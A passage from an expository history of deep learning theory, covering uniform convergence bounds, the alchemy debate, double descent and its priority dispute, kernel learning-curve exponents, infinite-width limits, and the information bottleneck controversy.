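Other theorists tried to make the bounds useful by applying them only to networks that training can reach, such as those whose weights stay near their starting values. They mostly relied on uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and true error are close for every classifier in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change with the number of training examples, m. For a five-layer network trained on MNIST, the test error fell as 1/m^0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data would cut the error by more than 60% but make the bounds almost five times larger. The problem was milder when the network processed more examples at each training step.

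Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem on which every bound of this type fails. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and consists of a signal and noise. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise z has D independent Gaussian coordinates, where D is much larger than m, and its squared length is close to 32. A linear classifier's weights start at zero, and training adds y times the input for each of the m training examples. The final weights are 2mu for the signal and Σ yᵢzᵢ for the noise.

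The classifier is right when its output times the label y is positive. The signal always contributes 2mu·2u = 4 to this product. On a new input, the noise contributes almost nothing because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the weights already contain that input's own noise, which adds about 32, for a total of about 36. Reversing the noise in every training input changes the total to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong.

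Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. With so few excluded, some dataset and its reversal will both remain. The bound must then cover a classifier whose true error is near zero but whose error on the reversed dataset is 100%, so the bound cannot be much below 100%. This holds even if the bound covers only classifiers that do very well on new inputs.

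Nagarajan and Kolter then found the same effect experimentally in a trained network. The network had 100,000 hidden units and learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error was low, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions near the training examples.

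They state that their theorem covers only bounds that limit the difference between training and true error in both directions. Nearly all existing bounds are of this kind. They also state that the theorem does not rule out success with explicit regularization or with methods other than uniform convergence. In 2020 Jeffrey Negrea and colleagues defended uniform convergence by applying it to a simplified stand-in for the trained classifier and bounding the remaining difference separately.

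### The alchemy speech

By then researchers were arguing publicly about the lack of explanations. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS for a paper he and Recht had written ten years earlier. In a speech they had prepared together, he compared machine learning to alchemy. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field relied more and more on tricks that work well but nobody understands.

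Rahimi's examples were mostly small and practical. One engineer had written to him that their network's error rose from under 25% to nearly 100% after another team changed how a software library rounds numbers. Rahimi also showed that gradient descent stopped making useful progress on a network with just two linear layers, although an older optimization method solved the problem. Another example was batch normalization, a widely used step that rescales the values inside a network during training. Its inventors said it speeds up training by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the changes in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Rahimi complained that nobody had defined this shift precisely or shown why reducing it should help.

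Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems rather than proofs about full-sized networks. In 2018 he and several colleagues proposed that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter, and run basic sanity tests on its results, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. Rahimi thought alchemy was acceptable for sharing photographs but not for the more important systems people were starting to build. Recht took physics as the model. He admired how physicists shrink a problem to a toy version and devise simple experiments to explain it, the blog Awesome Capital (2018) reported.

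Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then led AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers had built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and airplanes before aerodynamics, and that theorists rarely study anything complicated until it has practical importance. He also thought the speech was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favor of methods they could prove things about. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light, and said that anyone unhappy with the state of theory should work on it.

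LeCun's history is a good argument against requiring proof before using a method. It does not answer Rahimi's complaint about batch normalization, because researchers could have tested that explanation without a theory. LeCun also leaves out another reason people gave up neural networks, which is that simpler methods gave good results, as Bienenstock and Geman had pointed out.

### Mathematics as decoration

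Critics also objected to unnecessary mathematics. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained of "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress readers rather than clarify an argument. An experienced colleague once told Lipton that a paper of his needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. Steinhardt criticized one of his own papers for including a discussion that had little to do with its algorithm.

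Critics also objected to the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization." The paper included a theorem that the algorithm converges on convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, but Adam was meant for neural networks, whose training problems are not convex. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues showed that the proof was wrong by finding a one-variable convex problem on which Adam settles at the worst possible point. Engineers kept using Adam, whose popularity had never depended on the theorem.

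A third case began with a calculation from statistical physics. Yann Dauphin and colleagues cited it in 2014 in support of their argument that saddle points rather than local minima make networks hard to train. They wrote that in high dimensions all local minima of certain random functions probably have nearly the same error as the best one. Lipton and Steinhardt could not tell exactly what this meant. The difference in error might vanish as the dimension grows, or it might only be small for typical parameter values, which they thought more likely. A machine learning reader could easily have mistaken a partly numerical observation for a theorem. Lipton and Steinhardt found a related claim in the same paper, that minima tend to have lower error than saddle points, much clearer because Dauphin and colleagues had tested it.

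Lipton and Steinhardt wanted more careful experiments and praised the random-label study for producing insight without a new algorithm. They also cited Gábor Melis and colleagues, who found that a 1997 network design for language modeling beat its supposedly better successors once researchers tuned all of them equally well. They conceded that strict standards can slow a field down. The 2012 network that started the boom in image recognition combined several techniques without separate tests of each, some of which later turned out to be unnecessary.

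### Proofs, experiments and approximate theories

People who said that machine learning lacked theory were therefore asking for different things. Learning theorists still wanted proofs. Physicists wanted an approximate theory that predicts measurements, which is also the aim of learning mechanics. Rahimi, Recht, Lipton and Steinhardt mainly wanted controlled experiments that change one thing at a time to find what causes an effect.

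Within two years of the alchemy speech, researchers had studied batch normalization through experiments, proofs and approximate calculations. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2018) added random shifts to the values just after the normalization step, so that each layer's inputs varied more than in a network without batch normalization. The altered network still trained faster, which is strong evidence against the original explanation that batch normalization works by keeping those inputs stable. They also proved that, under certain conditions, normalizing a layer makes the training error change more gently as the weights change. In 2019 Greg Yang and colleagues used an approximation for very wide networks to calculate that batch normalization makes gradients grow exponentially with depth. They predicted that very deep networks of a plain design would not train with it, and their experiments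 confirmed this.

A method may have a proven benefit that is not the main reason it works, so neither the proof nor the calculation could have replaced the experiment. But an engineer could not have learned from the experiment how deep a network could be. LeCun and Rahimi both talked about "understanding", and they may have disagreed partly because they did not separate these aims.

### The physicists' proposals

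Charles Martin, a consultant, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at Berkeley, answered the random-label experiment within a year in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017). They agreed that generalization needed rethinking but thought that physicists had done much of the work in the 1990s. They wrote that most machine learning theorists had ignored statistical mechanics since the revival of neural networks. They attributed this to the difficulty of the calculations, the strong assumptions about data, and the replica method's reputation for lacking rigor.

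Their "Very Simple Deep Learning" model uses two numbers to describe a network. The load α is the number of correctly labeled examples divided by the network's effective capacity. The temperature τ represents randomness in training and is higher when training stops early. Randomizing some labels lowers α. If α falls below a critical value, the network enters a phase in which it still fits its training data but does badly on new data. The ±1 perceptron has a similar transition. Stopping training earlier may return the network to the phase in which it does well on new data.

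Martin and Mahoney described their account as qualitative and did not calculate a critical value for any real network, which makes it hard to test. The evidence at the time was not especially favorable. Zhang and colleagues had reported that test error rose steadily, rather than jumping, as they randomized more labels. The model can allow for a steady rise because the transition may disappear at high temperatures, but then it is compatible with either result. Martin and Mahoney also wrote that early stopping was the only setting with a substantial effect on overfitting, but Zhang and colleagues had seen no benefit from it on CIFAR10. On ImageNet, early stopping could have raised test accuracy from 59.8% to at most 63.2%, whereas adding altered copies of the training images raised it to 73.0%.

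In 2020 Zdeborová argued that machine learning lacked theory because too few people worked between the learning theorists, who demanded full mathematical rigor, and the engineers, who tried to lower the test error. She compared the situation to physics in the early twentieth century, when experiments on light had produced results that no existing theory could explain. She suggested that physicists could contribute experiments designed to reveal unexpected behavior, and simplified models like the Ising model.

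A theory of deep learning has to combine the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data, and she acknowledged that physicists had not yet done this. The early physics papers had assumed unstructured inputs and at most two layers, and had not solved the equations for gradient-based training. A theory cannot ignore the structure of the data, because training even a small network can be computationally infeasible for the worst possible data. Her description of machine learning was a little unfair, however, because the random-label study she cited was exactly the kind of experiment she was asking for, and computer scientists had carried it out.

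A discussion below *The paper that killed deep learning theory* contains a less encouraging comparison with physics. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the sun was about 20 million years old, far too young to fit the fossil record. He did not know about radioactivity or mass-energy equivalence, and the essay's author doubts that any further calculation could have corrected him. If deep learning theory is missing something equally basic, Zdeborová's call for experiments is more important than her call for models.

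In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts (2021), a theoretical physicist at MIT, gave a reason to expect physicists' methods to work on machine learning. A system of 100 parts has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of them, and if a theory gave each combination its own interaction strength, measuring those strengths would take about as many experiments as the theory could ever predict. Physical laws are learnable because they are sparse, meaning they have far fewer parameters. If only pairs interact, there are 4,950 strengths to measure, and if each part interacts only with its neighbors on a three-dimensional grid, there are about 300. Roberts argued that machine learning also depends on sparse structure, and invited physicists to study networks as they would study nature. The analogy makes the project plausible, but it does not show that a few quantities are enough to describe a trained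 network.

Roberts, Sho Yaida and the mathematician Boris Hanin tried to find such quantities in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book posted in 2021. They began with networks of infinite width. Before training, each unit in such a network adds up a huge number of small random contributions, so its values follow a bell curve. With the usual scaling, training barely changes what any single hidden unit responds to. The calculations are easy, but the network cannot learn new features, which most researchers consider essential to deep learning. The book treats finite width as a series of corrections to this case, much as physicists treat weak forces between particles. Each layer adds to the corrections, so their size depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/n.

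A network with only linear layers shows where the ratio comes from. Each layer multiplies a vector by an n × n matrix of random numbers with variance 1/n. This leaves the squared length of the vector unchanged on average but multiplies it by a random factor with variance 2/n. After L layers, the variance of the squared length, relative to the square of its mean, is

(1 + 2/n)ᴸ − 1 ≈ 2L/n

With 1,000 units per layer and ten layers, the squared length typically varies by about 14% from one random network to another. With 1,000 layers, it varies by about 250%, and the approximation on the right is no longer accurate. The starting variance also has to be right, because if it were 10% too large, the average squared length would grow about 14,000-fold over 100 layers.

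When L/n is almost zero, the infinite-width theory is accurate. When it is small but not negligible, the first correction describes how the network's features change during training. When it approaches 1, the corrections become as large as the terms they correct, and networks that differ only in their random starting weights behave very differently. The book's derivations are mostly heuristic, although Hanin and Mihai Nica had already proved that depth divided by width controls this variation in a class of random networks.

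Unlike Martin and Mahoney's model, this theory gives formulas that researchers can check against a network of known size. It deals mainly with plain, fully connected networks, and its expansion parameter describes the network, not the data. It therefore could not explain why the networks of Zhang and colleagues performed so well on real photographs.

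## 2017 to 2022: Double descent and other results found more than once

The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had far more weights than training examples, yet they did well on new photographs. Statistics textbooks led readers to expect the opposite, because a model with too few adjustable numbers misses the pattern in the data and one with too many fits the noise. A plot of test error against model size should therefore look like a U. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the plot to much larger models and found that test error falls, rises to a peak where the model can just fit the training data, then falls again. They named this pattern double descent.

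Their clearest experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The model passed each image through N fixed random functions and adjusted only the weights that combined them. At N = 10,000 it classified new digits no better than chance. With more functions it improved until it beat the best of the smaller models. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and networks with one trained hidden layer gave similar curves. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, the network's error on new digits peaked at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units, because the network had to fit ten outputs for every digit.

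Physicists and pattern recognition researchers had been publishing versions of this behavior since 1989, although Belkin and his coauthors suggested that earlier researchers might have overlooked it. How much the earlier researchers had found depends on the kind of model and the part of the curve. A calculation for linear models helps to separate these cases.

### Test error on both sides of the peak

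Suppose each example has p independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and its label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The squares of the true weights add up to r², the signal strength. A researcher with n examples chooses the weights that minimize the squared training error. If p is greater than n, the researcher takes the shortest weight vector that fits the examples exactly, as in Zhang and colleagues' linear model. The excess risk is the average squared error on new examples minus σ², the error that no method can avoid. In this model, the excess risk equals the squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones.

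When p is less than n, that distance comes entirely from noise. Let X be the table of features, with one row per example, and ε the list of noise values. The fitted weights differ from the true ones by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. The average squared length of this difference is σ² times the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. For Gaussian features, the trace averages p/(n − p − 1).

When p is greater than n, the examples determine the weights in only n of the p directions. The shortest solution sets the weights to zero in all the others, which on average loses a share 1 − n/p of the signal. The noise adds σ²n/(p − n − 1), the same expression as before with n and p exchanged. If n and p grow together with γ = p/n fixed, the results are

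excess risk = σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

excess risk = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, proved both formulas without assuming Gaussian features. Their analysis is both average-case and rigorous. The table gives values of the formulas for a weak and a strong signal. Its last column is for ridge regression with the best penalty, which in this model is λ = pσ²/r².

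| p/n | Excess risk | r² = 1, σ² = 1 | r² = 5, σ² = 1 | r² = 5, σ² = 1, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | σ² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9σ² | 9.00 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 0.5r² + σ² | 1.50 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 0.9r² + 0.11σ² | 1.01 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

The risk grows without limit near p = n because the training inputs hardly vary in some directions. Least squares divides by that small variation to find the weight in such a direction, so a little noise changes the weight a lot. With more features, the shortest solution can spread its fit to the noise over more weights, and the noise adds less error. This model has no peak without noise. The best ridge penalty also removes the peak, as the steady rise in the last column shows.

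In this simplest case, the second descent is real but not very useful. Predicting zero for every example gives an excess risk of r². With the weak signal, the larger models never do better than that. With the strong signal, the lowest risk beyond the peak is 3.47, at p/n = 1.81, more than three times the risk at p/n = 0.5.

The same formulas also describe how the excess risk changes as data accumulate. With 1,000 features and the strong signal, it falls from 4.61 with 100 examples to 3.50 with 500, rises to 9 with 1,111, and falls to 1 with 2,000. More data can therefore make this method worse. Physicists plotted their curves this way, against the number of examples per weight.

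Larger models can predict better than small ones that leave out useful features. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) considers a model fitted to 40 examples using p features chosen at random from 100 relevant ones. The missing features act as extra noise. When the true squared weights sum to 1 and the noise variance is 0.04, the paper's formula gives a total squared error of 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20, about 26 with 38 and 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model is best. But if the squared weights fall as 1/j² and the researcher knows which features matter most, using the best 14 gives an error of only 0.12. A large model is therefore a good choice when nobody knows which features to keep.

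Hastie and colleagues found a case closer to real networks, in which the features are many noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities. Each new feature then adds information about those quantities, so the risk can keep falling as p grows. A very wide network can behave much like these linear models because training barely changes its features, but Hastie and colleagues warn that the comparison may not hold for networks that learn their features.

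For nonlinear models, Belkin and his coauthors explain the second descent by smoothness. A larger class of functions contains every function in the smaller class, so its smoothest fit to the data is at least as smooth. When they fitted ten points with 40 random functions, the scaled length of the weight vector was about 695. With 4,000 functions it was about 159, and the curve looked much less jagged. *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey by Belkin, calls choosing the smoothest function that fits the data a pure form of Occam's razor. The argument works only if smoothness is the right preference for the problem, and nobody can check that from the training data alone.

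### Who found double descent first

Parts of the linear calculation predate all of these papers. In 1983, Leo Breiman and David Freedman computed the risk for p up to n, but not beyond, in the same Gaussian model that Belkin, Hsu and Xu used. Twelve years later, Breiman asked why networks with very many parameters do not overfit.

François Vallet, J.-G. Cailton and Philippe Refregier, of the French electronics company Thomson-CSF, trained linear classifiers on artificial data and reported in a 1989 physics letter that test error peaked and then fell as the number of examples grew. *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, 1989) traced the peak to the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which measure how much the inputs vary in each direction. This is essentially the modern explanation,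 and the three also proposed two remedies. Manfred Opper and colleagues supplied the first theory in 1990, calculating that, for infinitely large systems, the error of the same method falls on both sides of the point where the number of examples equals the number of weights.

Pattern recognition researchers called the effect "peaking". In 1998 Šarūnas Raudys and Robert Duin split the error of a linear classifier into three parts and attributed the peak to small, poorly estimated eigenvalues. The same year, Marina Skurichina and Duin found that adding purely random features could improve a classifier at the peak. In 2000 Duin plotted error against the number of features for real data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review by Tom Viering and Marco Loog, notes that the term is confusing because it also refers to an older observation about adding too many features.

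Later work extended to neural networks. In 2017 Madhu Advani and Andrew Saxe analyzed how early stopping and ridge penalties affect the linear model when p and n grow together, and related the results to network training. In October 2018, two months before Belkin and his coauthors posted their paper, Stefano Spigler and colleagues compared the threshold in deep networks to jamming. Grains can all avoid overlapping only below a certain density, and similarly a network can fit every training example only if it has enough weights. Spigler's group found that test error peaks near this transition.

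Mario Geiger, Spigler and others then used the physics to explain the second descent. They argued that trained networks differ because their starting weights are random, and that these differences shrink as the networks grow. Averaging several networks just above the threshold should then give much of the benefit of a very large one, and their experiments supported this. Engineers can use this prediction, which they could not get from the name "double descent" or the linear formula.

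Belkin and his coauthors cited Advani and Saxe, Spigler's group and a 1997 paper by Siegfried Bös and Opper, but none of the work from 1989 and 1990. Loog, Viering and colleagues pointed this out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), a letter to the journal that had published Belkin's paper. They cited Vallet, Opper and Duin to argue that researchers had not overlooked double descent, but acknowledged that the new findings for networks and forests went significantly further.

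The published answer, *REPLY TO LOOG ET AL* (May 2020), was one page long and subtitled "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon". Belkin, Hsu and Xu made the same distinction that October in a revision of their own paper. They wrote that the shape of the curve appears throughout the earlier literature, cited Vallet and Opper, and described the letter as a prehistory that focuses on the peak. They also cited a 1991 paper that LeCun wrote with Ido Kanter and Sara Solla, long before the subject had its current name.

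| Work | Error plotted against | Models | What it established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallet's group, 1989 | Number of examples | Linear | Peak and second descent in experiments |
| Opper's group, 1990 | Examples per weight | Linear | Peak and second descent by calculation |
| Duin, 2000 | Number of features | Linear | Similar curves on real data |
| Spigler's group, 2018 | Network size | Deep networks | Peak and second descent, compared with jamming |
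| Belkin and colleagues, 2018 | Model size | Random functions, small networks, forests | A common pattern, often with the lowest error beyond the peak |

Loog's group was right about linear models, where the older work had found the second descent as well as the peak, so the term "peaking" describes only part of the result. But a plot against the number of examples cannot show that a larger model is better than the best small one, because the model stays the same size. Duin's plots came closest to showing such an advantage. The work on networks produced the claim that mattered to machine learning researchers, that making a network much larger than needed to fit the data can help, and Spigler's group deserves part of the credit.

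A technical difference also counts against treating the 1989 peak and the network peak as the same discovery. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) observed that the linear peak occurs when the number of examples equals the number of inputs, while the network peak occurs when it is close to the number of weights. Researchers often confused the two because the model is only just able to fit the data at both. In a nonlinear network, both peaks can appear in the same curve.

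Some statisticians doubt that the older methods depart from the U-shaped error curve. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) repeated Belkin's experiments with trees and linear regression. The forest experiment increased model size by adding leaves to one tree until it could grow no further, then by adding more trees. Error plotted against either quantity alone had no second descent, and switching from leaves to trees earlier moved the peak. Linear regression makes a similar switch when the number of features, p, equals the number of observations, n. Beyond that point, extra features improve the n directions that the method uses but add no new ones to fit. The paper tested no deep networks, so its argument leaves that case open.

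They also give a good reason why statisticians missed the curve. Statisticians often measured error on new labels for the same inputs, and by that measure a model that fits its training data exactly gains nothing from more parameters. Belkin and his coauthors offered other reasons, including that statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features and otherwise almost always used regularization. Engineers stop training early and tune their settings on held-out data, so they rarely see the peak either.

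### Two exponents for the same learning curve

In the second case, statisticians and physicists seemed to disagree about how fast the error of kernel ridge regression falls as the number of training examples n grows. Kernel ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs, and it chooses the weights by ridge regression. If the error falls as n^(−b), a larger b means faster learning.

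A kernel, the function that measures similarity, splits any target into components, from those it learns most easily to those it learns last. Suppose the first k components leave a share k^(−a) of the target unexplained. Learning each component also costs about σ²/n in fitted noise, so the error is roughly

k^(−a) + σ²k/n

A method with n examples can learn at most about n components. Without noise it should learn all of them, and the error falls as n^(−a). With noise, the best ridge penalty balances the two terms, which gives k ≈ (n/σ²)^(1/(1+a)), and the error falls only as n^(−a/(1+a)). For a = 1, the error falls as n^(−1) without noise and n^(−1/2) with noise. This heuristic fails for targets that are very smooth relative to the kernel, because ridge regression then cannot exploit all the smoothness.

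Andrea Caponnetto and Ernesto De Vito proved the slower rate in 2007 for noisy data. Their theorem is a worst-case bound over a class of distributions in which the kernel's eigenvalues fall as a power law and the target satisfies a smoothness condition, and they proved that no method can do better over the whole class. In 2020 physicists derived the faster rate for data without noise, assuming that the features behave like Gaussian variables. Among them were Spigler and Geiger with Matthieu Wyart and, separately, Blake Bordelon with Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan. A reader who compared only the exponents might have concluded that one side was wrong.

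Hugo Cui, Bruno Loureiro, Florent Krzakala and Zdeborová showed in 2021 that both rates can occur on the same learning curve. They started from a formula for the error with Gaussian features that allows any amount of noise and any penalty, then worked out how it behaves when the eigenvalues and the target's components follow power laws. With the best penalty, the error first falls at the noise-free rate and later slows to the noisy one. The change comes when the noise-free error has dropped to about the noise level:

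n ≈ (1/σ²)^(1/a)

For a = 1 and a noise variance of 0.0001, the slope changes at 10,000 examples. Before this point, ten times as much data makes the error ten times smaller, and afterwards only about three times smaller. Without a penalty, k stays close to n, the noise term stays close to σ², and the error stops falling. Cui and colleagues also saw the change of slope on real datasets.

This explains why each group had seen only part of the curve. A statistician who fixes the noise and lets n go to infinity always passes the change, while a physicist who simulates nearly noise-free data with a few thousand examples may never reach it. In the noisy range, the physicists' average-case analysis gives the same exponent as the statisticians' worst-case theorem, so the Gaussian assumption does not make the answer too optimistic there.

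The physicist Peter Sollich and Anason Halees had already found both rates for an important special case. They studied Gaussian-process regression, which makes the same predictions as kernel ridge regression, when the target comes from the random process that the kernel describes. *The Shape of Learning Curves* reports their results for eigenvalues that fall as i^(−s), where i is the component's rank. The error falls as n^(−(s−1)) while it is well above the noise level, and as n^(−(s−1)/s) once it is well below. Setting a = s − 1 gives the exponents above. For the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random path that keeps returning to its average, s is 2 and the exponents are 1 and ½, which agrees with exact calculations.

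Sollich first thought that his approximations might be bounds, but he and Halees found counterexamples. They also constructed problems with the same eigenvalues but different learning curves. So the exponents follow from the eigenvalues only under further assumptions, which the 2021 analysis states.

### Two ways to make every layer infinitely wide

In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that a network with random weights and one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens, meaning that its outputs on any finite set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. This follows from the central limit theorem, because each output is a sum of independent contributions from the hidden units.

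Two papers at the 2018 ICLR conference extended this result to deep networks. Jaehoon Lee, Yasaman Bahri and colleagues at Google, several of whom had trained as physicists, wrote one. Alexander Matthews and colleagues, mostly at Cambridge, wrote the other. Both groups found the same Gaussian process and the same layer-by-layer rule for calculating it.

The difficulty starts with the second hidden layer, whose units all receive values from the same random first layer. If those values happen to be large, every second-layer unit gets large inputs. The units are therefore not independent, and the ordinary central limit theorem doesn't apply to their sum. Lee and colleagues took the layer widths to infinity one at a time. With an infinitely wide first layer, the shared randomness averages out and the second-layer units become independent. The theorem then applies to the second layer, and the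 same argument repeats for each later layer.

Each step is valid, but the result describes a network whose first layer is infinitely wider than its second. Engineers build networks with finite layers of similar width and enlarge them by widening every layer. Matthews and colleagues therefore let all the widths grow together. The units then remain dependent at every stage, so they had to prove that the dependence fades quickly enough. They did this with a version of the central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, whose joint distribution stays the same when the variables are reordered.

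A mathematician cannot assume that the two procedures agree. For example, the fraction a/(a + b) tends to 1 if a goes to infinity first, to 0 if b does, and stays at ½ if a and b are equal as they grow. Physicists took the same kind of risk when they exchanged limits in the replica method.

A network with only linear layers shows when the order matters. For a bell curve centered at zero, the average fourth power is 3 times the square of the variance. For the output of a random linear network with two hidden layers of widths n₁ and n₂, the factor is

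3(1 + 2/n₁)(1 + 2/n₂)

This tends to 3 however the widths grow, so the shortcut is harmless here. With L hidden layers of width n, the factor is 3(1 + 2/n)ᴸ, so the ratio of depth to width matters, as in the book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. If depth and width grow together, with L = n, the factor tends to 3e², or about 22, and the output is far from Gaussian. Matthews and colleagues proved their theorem for a fixed number of layers, so it does not cover this case.

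Lee and colleagues used the Gaussian process directly to classify images from MNIST and CIFAR10, and found that the accuracy of trained networks approached that of the Gaussian process as the networks widened. Researchers could start from their paper to try the method, but needed the other paper to build a proof on the result.

### When a second derivation does harm

To distinguish harmful reinvention from a useful second derivation, one can rewrite the later result in the older field's notation, with all its assumptions, and cross out whatever the older paper already contains. If a stronger theorem or a new experiment remains, the second derivation was useful, though it may still need to cite the older paper. If nothing remains, the duplication was harmful only if it set someone back, for example by making them repeat years of work or go without a known remedy.

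The two Gaussian-process papers easily pass the test, since neither contains the other's main contribution. Cui and colleagues also pass, because their treatment of other targets and penalties and their explanation of the apparent contradiction were new, even after the 2007 theorem and the work of Sollich and Halees. Specht's 1991 regression network fails the first part of the test because Nadaraya and Watson had already published its formula.

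Double descent was partly a rediscovery. The finding that a linear model's error can peak and fall again was mostly not new, because Vallet, Opper and Duin had already described it. Hastie and colleagues added a proof for more general data, and Spigler's and Belkin's groups extended the work to neural networks. The duplication did little practical harm. Vallet's group had proposed remedies for the peak in 1989, but engineers in 2018 already used regularization and early stopping for other reasons. The main harm was that the earlier researchers lost credit, and Loog's letter restored some of it soon after the Belkin group's paper appeared in the journal.

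Only someone who knows both literatures can apply this test. Vallet's group called the method the "pseudo-inverse solution", Duin called it the "pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant", and Hastie and colleagues called it "ridgeless" least squares. A reviewer who searched for one of these names could easily have missed papers that used the other two.

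## 2018 to 2025: Physics-style papers in machine learning peer review

Machine learning conferences publish many of their reviews, so anyone can read reviewers' objections to physics-style papers and the authors' replies. ICLR posts reviews of both accepted and rejected papers on OpenReview, a public website. For years NeurIPS published reviews only of accepted papers, so its archive from that time omits the objections that led to rejections.

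### An early exchange about the replica method

The computer scientist Edalat (2013) submitted *Capacity of strong attractor patterns to model behavioural and cognitive prototypes* to NIPS. The paper studies Hopfield networks that store some patterns more than once. A network of N neurons can recall a pattern stored d times while also holding about 0.138d²N ordinary patterns, so storing a pattern three times raises the limit ninefold. Physicists had calculated the capacity of Hopfield networks with the replica method. Edalat calls this method "mathematically unjustifiable" in the abstract and instead uses Lyapunov's version of the central limit theorem, which covers independent variables with different distributions.

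One reviewer noticed that a proof treated two quantities as independent although one is partly made from the other. Edalat replied that the dependence shrinks as 1/N, and cited a standard textbook by the physicist John Hertz and colleagues that calls the two quantities independent. The proof was meant to replace a physicists' method, but he defended it with the kind of argument physicists use. His reply is also incomplete, because the number of patterns in the main theorem grows in proportion to N, and N errors of size 1/N can add up to a total that does not vanish. The reviewer was satisfied anyway and recommended acceptance.

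Another reviewer, who was not an expert on the question, thought the analysis looked sound but doubted that a general NIPS audience would know the problem. This reviewer also pointed out that the paper mentioned the replica method without presenting it and had no conclusion. Edalat blamed the page limit. Although the proofs were the paper's main contribution, he offered to drop the proofs of two lemmas and shorten the proof of the theorem to make room to explain the replica technique and why the result mattered. He also complained that the scores were too low for the first justified method in three decades. NIPS accepted the paper.

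### Tishby's two phases

The best-documented dispute concerned a theory by Naftali Tishby, who had calculated learning curves with Seung and Sompolinsky around 1990. In 1999 Tishby, Fernando Pereira and the physicist William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data X into a shorter description T that still predicts some target Y. It chooses T to minimize

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

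Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another, and β sets the weight of prediction relative to compression.

In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested treating each layer of a deep network as such a description. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured what happens during training. They trained a network to give a yes-or-no answer for each of 4,096 inputs, which were strings of 12 bits. The layers after the input had 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, and the hidden neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1.

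All the inputs were equally likely, so a layer that responds differently to each one has 12 bits of information about the input. If exactly two inputs share each response, the layer has 11 bits, and if it has only two equally common responses, it has 1 bit. To count distinct responses, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded the bin of every neuron for every input. The network always responds to the same input in the same way, so I(X;T) is the entropy of the recorded combinations, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of inputs that produce each combination.

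They reported a fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about both the input and the label, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They argued that this compression is why deep networks do well on new data.

Their explanation came from the physics of diffusion. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a random batch of examples. Late in training, the average gradient becomes smaller than its random variation from batch to batch, so the weights should wander like particles in a liquid and settle into the most random distribution compatible with a low training error. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that weights distributed this way also retain as little information about the input as possible. The abstract of *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, an invited talk at the American Physical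 Society's March 2018 meeting, describes deep networks as "provably optimal universal learning machines" for a certain class of problems.

### Changing the activation function

By then Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) had tested all three claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They ran Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code and saw the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which is more common in practice and outputs zero for negative inputs while leaving positive inputs unchanged. They divided the range of the ReLU outputs into 100 bins. With ReLU, the layers' information about the input rose and never fell.

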